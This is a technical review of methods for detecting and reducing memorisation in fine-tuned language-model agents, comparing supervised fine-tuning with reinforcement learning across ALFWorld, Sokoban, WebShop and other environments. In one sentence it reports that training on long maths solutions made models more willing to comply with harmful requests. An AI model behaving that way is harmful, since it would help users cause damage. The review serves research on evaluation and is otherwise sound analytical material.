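Before testing anything new, a tester should reproduce a known score. Singh and Kanjilal first ran π0.5 on the unchanged Object tasks and on the swapped positions. It succeeded in all 200 episodes of the unchanged tasks, and scored 0.195 on the swapped positions, against 0.17 on the leaderboard. These results are good evidence that their software ran the policy properly, though they could not have revealed a fault that also affected the leaderboard.

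### Choices that favour one agent

Fu and colleagues adjusted their example prompts on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, the untrained control, and then used them for every agent. This may have helped the control more than agents that had trained with other layouts. A fairer method is to put equal effort into adjusting each agent's prompt on tasks outside the test, or to use several prompts and report all the results.

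An example in the prompt can also produce behaviour that looks like memorisation of the environment. Caccia and colleagues tested a Llama model at several points while they fine-tuned it on web tasks. After 5,120 training samples, it did fairly well. After 10,240, it completed only one task, and whenever it had to change the current user, it began by clicking on a324, the element used in the prompt's worked example. The researchers write that the model appears to have memorised examples, but it could have been copying the number from the prompt. Changing the number in the example would test this, because a model that was copying would click on the new element, while one that had memorised the old number would still click on a324.

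Those results also show how much can depend on which checkpoint a researcher tests. Fu and colleagues trained their model for ten epochs and reported the checkpoint with the best average results. They don't mention using separate tasks to choose it. Picking the best of several noisy scores biases the result upwards. If ten checkpoints all had a true success rate of 50% on tasks like these, and their errors on a 134-task test were independent, the best would score about 57% on average. The real bias is probably smaller, because checkpoints of one model tend to fail on the same tasks. It can still favour a new method if researchers choose from fewer checkpoints for the methods they compare it with.

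A rewording may nominally keep the meaning but be unnatural in use. The synonyms in the renaming test include "unseal" for "open", "peruse" for "read", "bag" for "inventory" and "rinse" for "flush", which is arguably a different action. An untrained control can show whether such words are hard for models in general, and trying several synonyms for each command can show whether one odd choice caused the result.

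Generated paraphrases need checking because they can change an instruction's meaning. Singh and Kanjilal used a language model to write 20 paraphrases of each training instruction, and for six tasks some of the paraphrases changed the meaning. Moving an object can also change what an instruction refers to. If the instruction is to pick up the bowl next to the cookie box, the bowl has to stay next to the box. Fei and colleagues restricted their changes to preserve such relations.

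### Checklist

1. Write down the suspected memorised mapping and the action it would produce after the change.
2. Reproduce a known score on the unchanged test.
3. Run the same model without the fine-tuning on both versions, and add a stronger control if it scores near zero.
4. Show that every changed task can be solved.
5. Record the exact input that reaches the agent, and include a change that should succeed.
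6. Choose prompts and checkpoints on tasks outside the test, with equal effort for each agent.
7. Use several natural rewordings and report each one separately.
8. Publish the number of tasks, the result for each task and the margins of error.
9. Report changes in points and as a share of the original score, along with errors by type of command and how often the agent recovers.

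## Testing in unseen environments and comparing training methods

Renaming a command or moving an object tests for a memorised association that the tester already suspects. A held-out environment has different commands, observations, objects and goals from the training environment, so it can also expose associations that nobody thought to test for. It is closer to real use, where agents often encounter tools that weren't in their training recordings.

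However, failure in an unseen environment is weaker evidence of memorisation, because the new tasks may need knowledge the agent never had. An agent could have learned a general method for ALFWorld's household chores and still be unable to build an electrical circuit in ScienceWorld.

An untrained control, the same model before fine-tuning, solves part of this problem. Missing knowledge can explain a low score, but not a score below the control's, because the control lacks that knowledge too. A score below the control's means that the training did harm, though not necessarily through a memorised mapping. If the two scores are equal, the agent may simply have learned things that are true only in its training environment.

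### Agent-FLAN outside ALFWorld

Besides ALFWorld, Fu and colleagues tested their agents on the grid game BabyAI, ScienceWorld, the Jericho text adventures and a set of planning puzzles. The training data for Agent-FLAN and AgentRefine includes none of these four. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model | ALFWorld | BabyAI | SciWorld | Planning puzzles | Jericho |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
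| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 22.4 | 45.5 | 7.8 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Agent-FLAN, 8B | 67.2 | 25.0 | 1.1 | 8.3 | 0 |
| AgentRefine, 8B | 44.8 | 37.5 | 14.4 | 16.6 | 10.0 |
| LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct | 67.2 | 48.2 | 42.2 | 55.0 | 25.0 |
| Agent-FLAN, 70B | 80.5 | 32.1 | 5.5 | 25.0 | 0 |
| AgentRefine, 70B | 67.2 | 44.6 | 17.7 | 38.3 | 15.0 |

The small Agent-FLAN model scored three times as high as the control in ALFWorld, but only 1.1% in ScienceWorld, where the control scored 7.8%. The ScienceWorld scores are consistent with a test of 90 tasks, so Agent-FLAN probably completed one task and the control seven, a difference only just outside the margin of error. The progress rates are stronger evidence, at 10.9% for Agent-FLAN and 41.1% for the control. At 70B the difference is clear, since Agent-FLAN completed 5 tasks and the control 38.

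A larger model doesn't reliably close the gap between Agent-FLAN and the control. Agent-FLAN's ScienceWorld score was 14% of the control's at 8B and 13% at 70B. The share rose from 55% to 67% in BabyAI but fell from 83% to 45% in the planning puzzles. Both Agent-FLAN and the control scored higher at 70B than at 8B almost everywhere.

It is less clear how much of the gap comes from memorising ALFWorld because, as in the rewording test, the controls had general instruction training that the agents' base models lacked. At 70B, even AgentRefine, which never trained in ALFWorld, scored only 17.7% in ScienceWorld, against the control's 42.2%. Much of Agent-FLAN's deficit may therefore come from its base model's lack of instruction training. The remaining difference between Agent-FLAN and AgentRefine could come from memorisation or from AgentRefine's more varied data.

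Fu and colleagues also looked at the errors that earlier fine-tuned agents made in new environments. Most were malformed output, illogical reasoning or repetition. An agent that had memorised the format of its training environment would produce malformed output in a new one, but illogical reasoning could have many causes.

### Planning in ten familiar domains and two new ones

Missing knowledge is a weaker explanation for an agent's failure when the input contains all the rules. In the Planning Domain Definition Language, a domain file lists the possible actions, what each one requires and what it changes. A problem file gives the objects, the starting state and the goal. These two files contain all the information a general planner needs.

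Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, fine-tuned Qwen-3-1.7B, a small open model, on problems and solutions from ten planning domains. The data set had 40,000 examples, a fifth of them for validation. The model then wrote complete plans for new problems, and the program VAL checked whether each plan was executable and reached the goal. In the ten training domains, 82.9% of 1,000 plans were valid, but none of the 500 plans for two new domains, Rover and Briefcase, were valid.

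The failed plans had correct syntax, gave the actions suitable arguments and seldom broke a rule about when an action is possible, but they looped or wandered without approaching the goal. They don't look like recitation, because the model must have read the new actions from the domain file, which Agent-FLAN often failed to do with ALFWorld's reworded commands. However, the model lacked a way of choosing among the new actions. It may have learned a separate routine for each training domain, or a model of this size may be unable to plan in an unfamiliar domain. If the original model also scores zero in Rover and Briefcase, the fine-tuning failed to transfer to those domains but did no measurable harm there.

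Belcamino and colleagues trained three further versions to investigate the cause. For the anonymised version, they replaced all names with symbols such as a_0 and p_3, choosing new ones for every problem. For the compact version, they removed time stamps, brackets and the end marker from the plans. For the verifier-reward version, they took the compact version after a single pass over the data and trained it further by reinforcement learning, with VAL's verdict as the reward.

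| Valid plans (%) | Baseline | Anonymised | Compact | Verifier reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 90 | 100 | 4 | 92 |
| Maintenance | 98 | 0 | 99 | 98 |
| Parking | 56 | 45 | 62 | 14 |
| Satellite | 16 | 13 | 16 | 34 |
| Mean of ten familiar domains | 82.9 | 71.4 | 72.2 | 78.1 |
| Rover and Briefcase | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each version is a separately trained model, tested in the same format it was trained on, so the lower means for the anonymised and compact versions show how well a model can learn from those formats. They don't support the paper's inference that the model depends on surface form. Testing whether the baseline had memorised names would require giving anonymised problems to the baseline itself.

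The anonymised and compact versions' lower means also each come almost entirely from one domain. Without Maintenance, the baseline averages 81.2% and the anonymised version 79.3%. Without Blocksworld, the baseline averages 82.1% and the compact version 79.8%. The baseline's Blocksworld score went from 96% to 50% and back to 90% over three passes through the data, so the compact version's 4% on Blocksworld may partly reflect when training stopped. Each result comes from a single run.

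The anonymised version could not rely on familiar names, yet it solved most problems in the familiar domains and none in the new ones. Recognising names therefore can't fully explain the gap, although the model could still have recognised a domain by its structure.

The verifier-reward version tests whether training by imitation caused the failure to transfer. A plan earned 1 if it reached the goal (even if it differed from the recorded plan), 0.1 if it was executable but missed the goal, and −0.1 if it included an impossible action. Half a pass through the training data raised the share of valid plans from 51.9% to 80.1% in the familiar domains, but the model still failed completely in the new ones, so replacing imitation with reward did not produce transfer.

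### When a larger model does help

The 1.7B model may have been too small for this kind of transfer. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained four Qwen3 base models, with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on the same 20,480 maths problems with long solutions written by another model. It then tested them on maths and on other subjects, such as programming and science. The 14B model improved broadly, the 4B and 8B models improved less, and the 1.7B model gained little or got worse on every test. The 1.7B model also kept writing very long answers, which suggests that it had imitated the length of the solutions without learning the method.

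These reasoning tests had no environment, so they don't show that a larger agent would cope with unfamiliar tools. They do suggest why size helped here but not with Agent-FLAN. The long solutions contained methods that apply outside maths, such as checking a result and backtracking, and the larger models could learn them. A larger model can't learn a general method from recordings that don't contain one. However, the two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation.

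### The case for reinforcement learning

If imitation encourages memorisation, training on reward might avoid it. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence, comparing supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL). The researchers briefly trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B with SFT, then continued from the same checkpoint with either RL or more SFT, using equal amounts of computation.

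One task was GeneralPoints, a card game in which the model combines the numbers on four cards to make 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt included this rule. This changes the answer, because an equation that was right under the old rule is usually wrong under the new one.

The other task was V-IRL, in which the model follows directions through city streets. It trained with compass directions such as "north" and had to use relative ones such as "left" in the test. The correct turn stays the same, but the relative word for it depends on which way the model is facing, so this is harder than replacing one word with another.

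Both tasks had a text version and an image version. The researchers also tested cards of a different colour and routes in new cities, with the rules unchanged. The table gives percentage scores on the changed tests. For the new directions, the score is the share of correct steps.

| Change | Shared starting point | Reinforcement learning | More supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
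| Card values, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Directions, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Directions, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Card colour, images | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| New cities, images | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

The drop from 80.8% to 1.3% is hard to explain without a learned habit, because the starting model could already use the new directions. The benefit of reinforcement learning was less consistent, as it was very large in the new cities but only 3 to 3.5 points when the card values changed.

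Part of that small benefit depended on letting the model revise each answer after a checking program reported what was wrong. In the text version of the card game, with the same amount of computation, training with one check improved the score under the new rule by 0.48 points, while training with ten improved it by 5.99.

The title also suggests a sharper contrast than the experiments support, because reinforcement learning needed supervised fine-tuning first. Without it, the base model's answers were too disorganised to earn useful rewards, and every run failed. But when Chu and colleagues started reinforcement learning from a checkpoint that had undergone too much supervised fine-tuning, the model kept applying the old rule and never recovered.

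### Were the prompts to blame?

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* that supervised fine-tuning failed in such tests because the instructions never varied during training. They used GeneralPoints and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The Sokoban models trained with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", then had to use letters, numbers or random symbols instead.

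In an additional test, the prompt lists new commands but the game still accepts only the old ones. An agent that follows its instructions should fail this test, and one that ignores them should succeed. The table shows success rates in percent for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training | Usual commands | Letters | Numbers | Random symbols | New commands announced, old ones accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, answers only | 98 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 93 |
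| Supervised, with written reasoning | 100 | 73 | 80 | 22 | 3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 90 | 76 | 69 | 55 | 0 |

A drop under new names shows only that something went wrong, whereas the 93% confirms a specific prediction. The answers-only model was solving the puzzles correctly but writing its moves in the old words. This is a habit of form, in the sense used earlier, because its choice of moves was sound. The habit came from fine-tuning, since the models mostly used the new commands as instructed early in training and later stopped.

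Results on GeneralPoints differed by model. When face cards were announced as 5, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct never succeeded, but it scored 68% when the scoring secretly kept the old value of 10. The old rule affected its calculation and not just its wording. Qwen2.5-7B scored 23% under the announced rule and only 1% under the secret one, so fixed prompts don't affect every model in the same way.

When Lin and colleagues varied the command names during training, the Qwen model trained on answers alone solved 84% to 92% of the renamed puzzles, more than after reinforcement learning. Varying the names didn't help with unfamiliar numbers. When the face cards were worth 11, 12 and 13, this model scored 7%, compared with 80% after reinforcement learning. A supervised model trained on written reasoning scored 86%, even with a fixed prompt. Much of reinforcement learning's apparent advantage in this game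 therefore came from comparing a model that reasons in writing with one that only gives answers.

In Sokoban, the comparison is somewhat unfair to reinforcement learning. The model earned a reward only when its move matched the expert's, although other moves can also solve a puzzle. This removes one of the main differences between reinforcement learning and imitation. The Llama model solved only 43% of the ordinary puzzles after this training, so its poor results with new commands are weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general. The researchers also reported the checkpoint with the best average over the test conditions, which inflates every method's scores.

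### Were the amounts of training to blame?

A supervised model can also look worse because the researchers stopped training it too early. Ren and colleagues trained the 14B model for one pass over their data and found the familiar pattern of better maths scores but little improvement or a decline elsewhere. When they continued for eight passes, many of the other scores fell at first, then recovered and ended above those of the original model.

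Repeating training examples improved results in one comparison, although it might be expected to cause memorisation. With the same number of training steps, a model trained on eight passes over 2,500 examples scored 59.9% on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 46.8% for one pass over 20,000 examples. This benefit may not extend to agents. When Gu and colleagues trained agents on ScienceWorld for eight epochs, the performance gap between old and new tool names never closed.

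The content of the data mattered at least as much. On a programming test, the 14B model scored 37.5% before training, 55.1% after training on long, verified maths solutions, and 20.4% after training on short human solutions of mixed quality to the same problems. The loss function was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. Training on the long solutions also made the models more willing to comply with harmful requests.

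Reinforcement learning also usually gets more data. For each question, the model writes several attempts and learns from all of them, while a supervised model may see only one correct answer. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed this difference for Qwen2.5-7B, training on maths and testing on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on the twelve from 33.8 to 43.8, and supervised fine-tuning on one answer per question did worse.

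They then gave the supervised model as many correct answers as reinforcement learning had used, about 39,000, which closed most of the gap. Adding about 98,000 incorrect attempts, to match the total number of answers used in reinforcement learning, closed the rest. Incorrect attempts can help because many contain correct intermediate steps. When 90% of the training answers came from the reinforcement-learning model and 10% from a larger model, the supervised model outperformed the reinforcement-learning model.

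Two features of the experiment limit this conclusion. The most useful training answers came from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning, so supervised fine-tuning was passing on what that model had learned from reward. Answer format may also explain some of the differences. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, so guessing should score around 10%, but a supervised model trained on one answer per question from the larger model scored 1.1%, probably because many of its answers were in a format the scoring program couldn't read.

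Software bugs can also affect these comparisons. According to the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), bugs in the training framework caused some of the reported gains over supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

### Reinforcement learning in one environment

Work on agents had already shown that learning from reward doesn't prevent dependence on wording. In *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024) trained small language models by reinforcement learning in two text games. They presented the same information in four formats: as a list, in a different order, with tags around each part, and as ordinary prose. After training on the list alone, two of the models succeeded in over 90% of household tasks, up from at most 45%, but they did markedly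 worse when the information came in another format. Aissi and colleagues call this prompt overfitting, by analogy with the observational overfitting that Song and colleagues had found in video games.

In a larger study, *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters by reinforcement learning in one environment at a time and tested them in all five. In SearchQA, the only environment not described so far, the agent answers questions using a search engine. The table gives the change from the untrained 7B model's score, in percentage points.

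| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | +14.9 | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | +47.3 | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +65.4 | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | +21.8 |

The 7B agents improved by an average of 41.5 points in the environment they trained in and 3.4 points in the others. The 3B agents improved by 50.7 and 3.3 points, so the larger model gained about as much in other environments as the smaller one. Most of the 7B model's gain in other environments came from BabyAI, where scores rose after every kind of training. Without the BabyAI tests, that average gain falls to 1.7 points.

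The agents generalised well within an environment. The 7B model trained only on WebShop's easier tasks improved by 60.1 points on the harder ones, so it had learned more than the solutions to particular tasks. But the harder tasks use the same commands and page layout, so a policy that depended on either would still succeed.

Sometimes the skill itself transferred. Before training, the agent tended to paste a shopper's whole request into WebShop's search box. After training in SearchQA, it searched for the key details, and its WebShop score rose by 18.5 points. By contrast, an agent trained in ALFWorld got stuck repeating nearly identical searches in SearchQA.

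The worst drop was in the 7B model trained in BabyAI, whose WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues explain that BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, so the agent came to depend on the list. That may be part of the reason, but the 3B model trained on the same lists and its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4. Adding a list of valid actions to WebShop would test the explanation. If it is right, the 7B model's score should recover.

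This comparison shows that reinforcement learning in a single environment teaches an agent far more about that environment than about acting in general. All the trained agents learned from reward, so we can't tell from these results whether supervised agents would have done worse.

### Reasoning that no longer depends on the input

An agent trained by reinforcement learning usually writes out its reasoning before each action, and this reasoning can become formulaic. It still varies from one attempt to the next, but it would fit any task equally well. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) call this template collapse in *RAGEN-2*.

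Researchers often monitor training by measuring entropy, the variety of what a model writes. Let X be the input and Z the reasoning. Then

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

where H(Z) is the total variety, H(Z | X) is the variety among attempts at the same input, and the mutual information I(X; Z) measures how much the reasoning depends on the input. Suppose there are four equally common inputs and eight equally common thoughts. If the agent picks any of the eight at random regardless of the input, H(Z | X) is 3 bits and I(X; Z) is 0. If each input has two thoughts of its own, H(Z | X) is 1 bit and I(X; Z) is 2 bits. A developer who watched only H(Z | X) would prefer the agent that ignores its input.

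To estimate how much the reasoning depends on the input, Wang and colleagues calculate how probable each piece of reasoning is under every input in a batch, and count how often it is most probable under the input that produced it. If the reasoning ignores the input, this happens only by chance, or 1.6% of the time with 64 inputs. In their main experiments with a 3B model, this measure fell well before the success rate did. Across training runs, a related measure had a correlation of +0.39 with success, while the correlations for entropy were between −0.11 and −0.14. The related measure is therefore a better warning sign than entropy, but far from a reliable predictor.

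They attribute the collapse to tasks on which all the agent's attempts earn about the same reward. Such tasks give the agent little information about which attempt was better. The parts of the training objective that keep the model's outputs varied and the model close to its earlier version still apply, and they push the model in the same direction whatever the input.

An agent can write the same empty sentences every time and still choose its action according to what it observes, so template collapse doesn't necessarily mean that the agent has memorised its environment. A tester who finds formulaic reasoning should change the observation and check whether the action changes too.

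### What remains when data and prompts match

The Sokoban results allow the closest comparison of the two training methods on a task with several steps. When both were trained with fixed commands and written reasoning, the supervised Qwen model averaged 58% over the three sets of new commands and the reinforcement-learning model averaged 67%. This lead came entirely from the random symbols, and the supervised model was slightly ahead when averaged over letters and numbers. The overall gap of 9 percentage points is much smaller than the 67-point gap between reinforcement learning and supervised training on answers alone, which scored 0%.

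On reasoning tasks without an environment, the difference between the two methods disappears or reverses. Hou and colleagues found that the methods performed equally well when the total number of attempts was the same. Ren and colleagues gave both methods the same questions and the same number of updates, and supervised fine-tuning did better on all five reasoning tests, although the total computation differed.

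Even after matching, supervised fine-tuning differs from reinforcement learning in needing a source of good examples. In the experiments of both Lin and colleagues and Hou and colleagues, many of these examples came from a model trained by reinforcement learning. A developer who has only a few clean recordings from one expert is in a worse position than the researchers were in these studies.

It is still unclear which training method generalises better for agents that use tools over many steps. The reinforcement-learning agent in the Beijing sandbox adapted better to most changes than a supervised agent with the same score in the unchanged sandbox, but the two also differed in learning rate and in the attempts they learned from. A fairer test would train one agent by reinforcement learning, save all its attempts, and fine-tune a second copy of the starting model on them. Both agents would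 train with the same prompts and tool names, and the tester would then compare them with new tool names and in held-out environments.

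## Training that makes an agent less dependent on memorised mappings

Developers can make an agent less dependent on memorised mappings by varying the training data until those mappings stop working in training. They can also leave some steps out of the loss, or keep the agent unchanged and add a second model to choose among its attempts.

### New command names in every example

The easiest remedy is to vary the command names in the training data. If every recording uses "go to", a policy that ignores the list of commands can have the same loss as one that reads it. Suppose the developer instead picks a new name for the command in each example from 1,000 random words and explains it in the prompt. A policy that ignores the prompt can then give the right word an average probability of only 1/1,000, which adds at least log 1,000 ≈ 6.9 to the loss for each action. A policy that reads the prompt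 can bring this added loss close to zero.

Lin and colleagues did this in Sokoban. For each training example, they replaced "up", "down", "left" and "right" with four random words and defined each word in the prompt. The table shows success rates in percent for Qwen2.5-7B. The column for new commands gives the average success rate across the tests with letters, numbers and random symbols.

| Training | Usual commands | New commands | Larger room | Two boxes | Larger room and two boxes |
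|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only, fixed names | 98 | 0 | 64 | 35 | 19 |
| Answers only, varied names | 91 | 88 | 53 | 33 | 9 |
| Written reasoning, fixed names | 100 | 58 | 53 | 57 | 28 |
| Written reasoning, varied names | 100 | 98 | 74 | 58 | 40 |

After training with varied names, the answers-only model handled new commands almost as well as the usual ones. Varying the names also reduced its success rate from 93% to 0 in a test where the prompt listed new commands but the game accepted only the old ones, which confirms that the model had begun to follow the list. However, it lowered the model's score by 7 points on the usual puzzles and by up to 11 on harder ones. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost only one point on the usual puzzles. When the training examples contained written reasoning, varying the names did not lower scores.

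Producing the written reasoning takes more work than replacing the names, which needs only a short program. To get the reasoning, Lin and colleagues first trained a separate 8-billion-parameter model on each task by reinforcement learning, had it write 16 answers to every question, and kept the correct ones.

One experiment with the card game GeneralPoints varied the announced value of the face cards during training, for example 8 for all three, or 7, 8 and 9. This raised the answers-only Qwen model's standard score from 61% to 78%, and its score with face cards worth 5 from 23% to 71%. It did not help with values that the training cards never had, such as 11, 12 and 13.

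Lin and colleagues also tried to preserve the model's ability to follow instructions by keeping it close to its starting point. They added a penalty to the loss,

L′(θ) = L(θ) + α ‖θ − θ₀‖²

where θ₀ stands for the parameters before fine-tuning. In Sokoban, the strongest penalty raised Llama's average score with new commands from 0 to 59%, but lowered its score with the usual ones from 92% to 77%. Varied names gave 88% and 91%, so they were the better remedy. The result does fit the suspicion, raised by the different learning rates in the Beijing sandbox, that smaller changes to a model preserve more of its ability to follow new instructions.

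### Practising failures and refusals

Renaming commands gives an agent no practice at dealing with a broken tool. For this, Lv and colleagues developed Perturbation-Augmented Fine-Tuning (PAFT), which replaces a share α of the clean recordings with altered ones:

D = (1 − α) D_clean ∪ α G(D_clean)

G is the program that alters the recordings, and α is normally 0.3. Some altered recordings contain a reply that reports a problem, such as an outdated parameter value, followed by an action that corrects for it. Others end with a refusal after a necessary tool fails and has no substitute. In the rest, the tools have new names and reworded documentation.

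The table shows the results in the sandbox after 800 training steps. The first three columns give the change in accuracy as a percentage of the score on the unchanged test, and the last gives the share of unsolvable tasks that the agent refused. (The losses after training on clean recordings differ from the averages over three tools given earlier, so they may come from particular versions of each test.)

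| Training data | Description forbids the familiar use | Message naming another tool | Reversed dependence | Refusals after a fatal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | −29.8 | −8.5 | −8.5 | 12.2 |
| Clean recordings only | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2 |
| Clean plus altered replies | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7 |
| Clean plus refusals | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2 |
| Clean plus new names | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1 |
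| Clean plus all three | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6 |

Each kind of altered recording mainly fixed the failure it targeted. For messages about tools and for refusals, PAFT seems to prepare an agent for more situations rather than make it generally more robust. Lv and colleagues generated the alterations without reference to the specific variations in the test. But their altered replies include messages that redirect the agent to another tool, and their refusals follow a fatal error, so the training and the test share some kinds of situation. An agent that practised only with altered replies, some of which reported errors, still refused just 1.7% of the unsolvable tasks, so it had not learned to take error messages seriously in general.

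The other two tests are better evidence of general robustness. Training with new names can't teach an agent that two tools now depend on each other in the opposite order, or that a familiar tool has a different job. Yet this training alone reduced the loss from 28.0% to 10.6% on the reversed dependence and from 50.4% to 14.9% on the forbidden use. The agent had presumably learned to consult the documentation, which helps in both cases. On the reversed dependence, even full PAFT only returned the proportional loss to about its level before fine-tuning, though the agent now scored much higher on the unchanged tasks.

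After 200 training steps, PAFT's accuracy on the forbidden-use test was reported as 28.6% above the reference score. The reference is probably the score of the agent trained on clean recordings, which had reached only 65.6% by then. Taken literally, the figure would mean that the agent did better when its tools had changed. If the reference is the clean-trained agent's score, PAFT's accuracy on this test was about 84% after 200 steps and 79% after 800, and some of its early advantage came from learning the task faster. A developer should also compare PAFT with ordinary training on the unchanged tasks, because these figures would not show a loss there.

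The ratio does not have to be exactly 0.3. At 0.2, the loss on the reversed dependence was 15.8% and the refusal rate was 90.4%. At 0.4, the loss was 11.1% and the refusal rate was 96.4%, both close to the results at 0.3.

### Inventing whole environments

PAFT requires a developer to anticipate what will change. AgentRefine, the agent that Fu and colleagues tested on ALFWorld's reworded commands, was trained with a broader approach that varies nearly everything about the environment between recordings.

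GPT-4o makes each recording from a short description of a person, such as their profession or interests. It first writes a script for a game that fits the description, with places, objects (some of them distractions), a task, and a list of commands with a pattern that each valid command must match. It then writes a full playthrough, acting as both game master and player. After each move, the game master judges whether the player used a wrong parameter, acted in the wrong place or achieved nothing. A checking program sends back playthroughs that break the rules, leave the task unfinished or contain fewer than two errors that the player then corrects.

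Training then maximises

J(θ) = Σₜ mₜ log π(aₜ | hₜ; θ)

where mₜ is 0 if the move was wrong and 1 otherwise. Suppose the player tries to take a lamp from the cellar while standing in the kitchen, learns that this is impossible, and goes to the cellar. The failed attempt stays in the history, but the loss counts only the move to the cellar. The agent can thus learn to recover from the mistake without learning to make it. When Fu and colleagues counted the wrong moves too, success in ALFWorld fell from 48.5% to 29.9%.

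Human annotators agreed with GPT-4 on 47 of the 50 moves it had labelled right and 41 of the 50 it had labelled wrong. Labelling a right move wrong does little harm because training skips that move, but the agent will imitate a wrong move labelled right.

To find out which part of the method matters, Fu and colleagues trained versions of AgentRefine on smaller data sets and tested them on the reworded commands. The full version used 8,000 recordings. The table gives success rates in percent, with means recalculated over only the four rewordings.

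| Training data | Original wording | Mean of the four rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 48.5 | 48.5 |
| Without errors and corrections | 49.3 | 48.7 |
| Half the recordings | 36.6 | 29.7 |
| Without the checking program | 25.4 | 25.7 |

Removing the errors and corrections from AgentRefine's training data made no difference to how well the agent coped with new wording, even though the method is named after correction. Halving the data lowered the score on the rewordings by 19 points, but it also lowered the score on the original wording by 12. Most of the extra loss on the rewordings came from one change, removing the space in labels, where success was only 13.4%.

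So the amount or variety of data may matter more for robustness to wording than practice at correcting errors. The experiment can't separate amount from variety because every recording has its own environment. Training on two recordings from each of 4,000 environments would help separate them. The effect of quantity is also uncertain, since AgentRefine's score on the original wording was 36.6% with 4,000 recordings, 48.5% with 8,000 and 44.8% with 32,000. None of these versions trained in ALFWorld, so they had no memorised commands that a change of wording could disrupt.

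The corrections seem to help in other ways. Across BabyAI, ScienceWorld, Jericho and the planning puzzles, the full version completed 22.2% of all tasks. The version without errors and corrections completed 16.3%. That difference could just about be chance, but the progress rate also fell in all four environments. The version with half the recordings completed 21.6%. A developer who expects new kinds of task therefore has some reason to include corrections, even if they don't protect against new wording.

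AgentRefine needs up to four calls to a strong model per recording. When the open model DeepSeek-v2.5 generated 4,000 recordings instead of GPT-4o, the success rate fell from 11.1% to 2.2% in ScienceWorld and from 36.6% to 32.0% in ALFWorld, though it rose slightly in BabyAI.

### General chat data and critical steps

A simpler method is to mix ordinary conversations into the training data, which Zeng and colleagues had already done for AgentLM. Fu and colleagues added ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, to AgentRefine's training data. The model's score on MT-bench, a test of instruction following, rose from 3.96 to 5.91, and its results in held-out environments also improved.

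Training on chat data mainly addresses the loss of general instruction following, which can look like memorisation in a test. It doesn't reliably remove a specific habit. AgentLM was trained mostly on chat data, but it still hardly ever used ALFWorld's new output labels in Gu and colleagues' renaming test.

Another approach is to imitate fewer of the expert's actions. *ATLAS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to mark at most 30% of the steps in each AgentGym recording as critical, such as those where the expert made a plan, noticed something important or corrected a mistake. Training used the whole recording as input but calculated the loss only on the critical steps. The table gives average scores.

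| Steps in the loss | Held-in environments | Held-out environments |
|---|---|---|
| All | 60.5 | 36.2 |
| Critical 30% | 65.9 | 38.4 |
| Random 30% | 59.9 | 38.0 |
| Non-critical 30% | 56.2 | 29.9 |

Training on the critical steps gave the best results in both columns, but so far its clearest benefit is a higher score in familiar environments. In held-out environments, random steps did almost as well, so the improvement over full imitation is weak evidence that careful selection helps. That improvement might come from imitating less of each recording, or from chance, since the differences are small. The poor result for non-critical steps does suggest that a bad selection can hurt. These scores don't show whether the method helps with reworded commands.

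### Choosing among several attempts

Xia and colleagues leave the agent's policy unchanged and train a second model, AgentRM, to judge the agent's attempts. They argue that fine-tuning a policy makes the recorded actions more likely and suppresses others that would work elsewhere, while a judging model only has to estimate how well an attempt is going. The agent attempts each task five times, and AgentRM selects the attempt it rates highest.

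To train AgentRM, they let an agent explore WebShop, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld and arranged the situations it reached in a tree. The value V of a situation estimates the final reward that the agent can expect from there. If the agent has visited the situation N times and then tries k new continuations with values V₁ to V_k, the value becomes

V ← (N V + Σᵢ Vᵢ) / (N + k)

For example, if a situation has a value of 0.5 after four visits and two new continuations both succeed, its value rises to 4/6 ≈ 0.67. AgentRM then learns to predict these values from the history by minimising the squared error.

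Xia and colleagues report an average success rate of 52.4% on the reworded ALFWorld commands, but this includes scores on the original commands, as do Fu and colleagues' averages. The average over the four rewordings alone is 51.3%, compared with 54.5% on the original commands. AgentRefine's 50.4% is too close for the difference to mean much.

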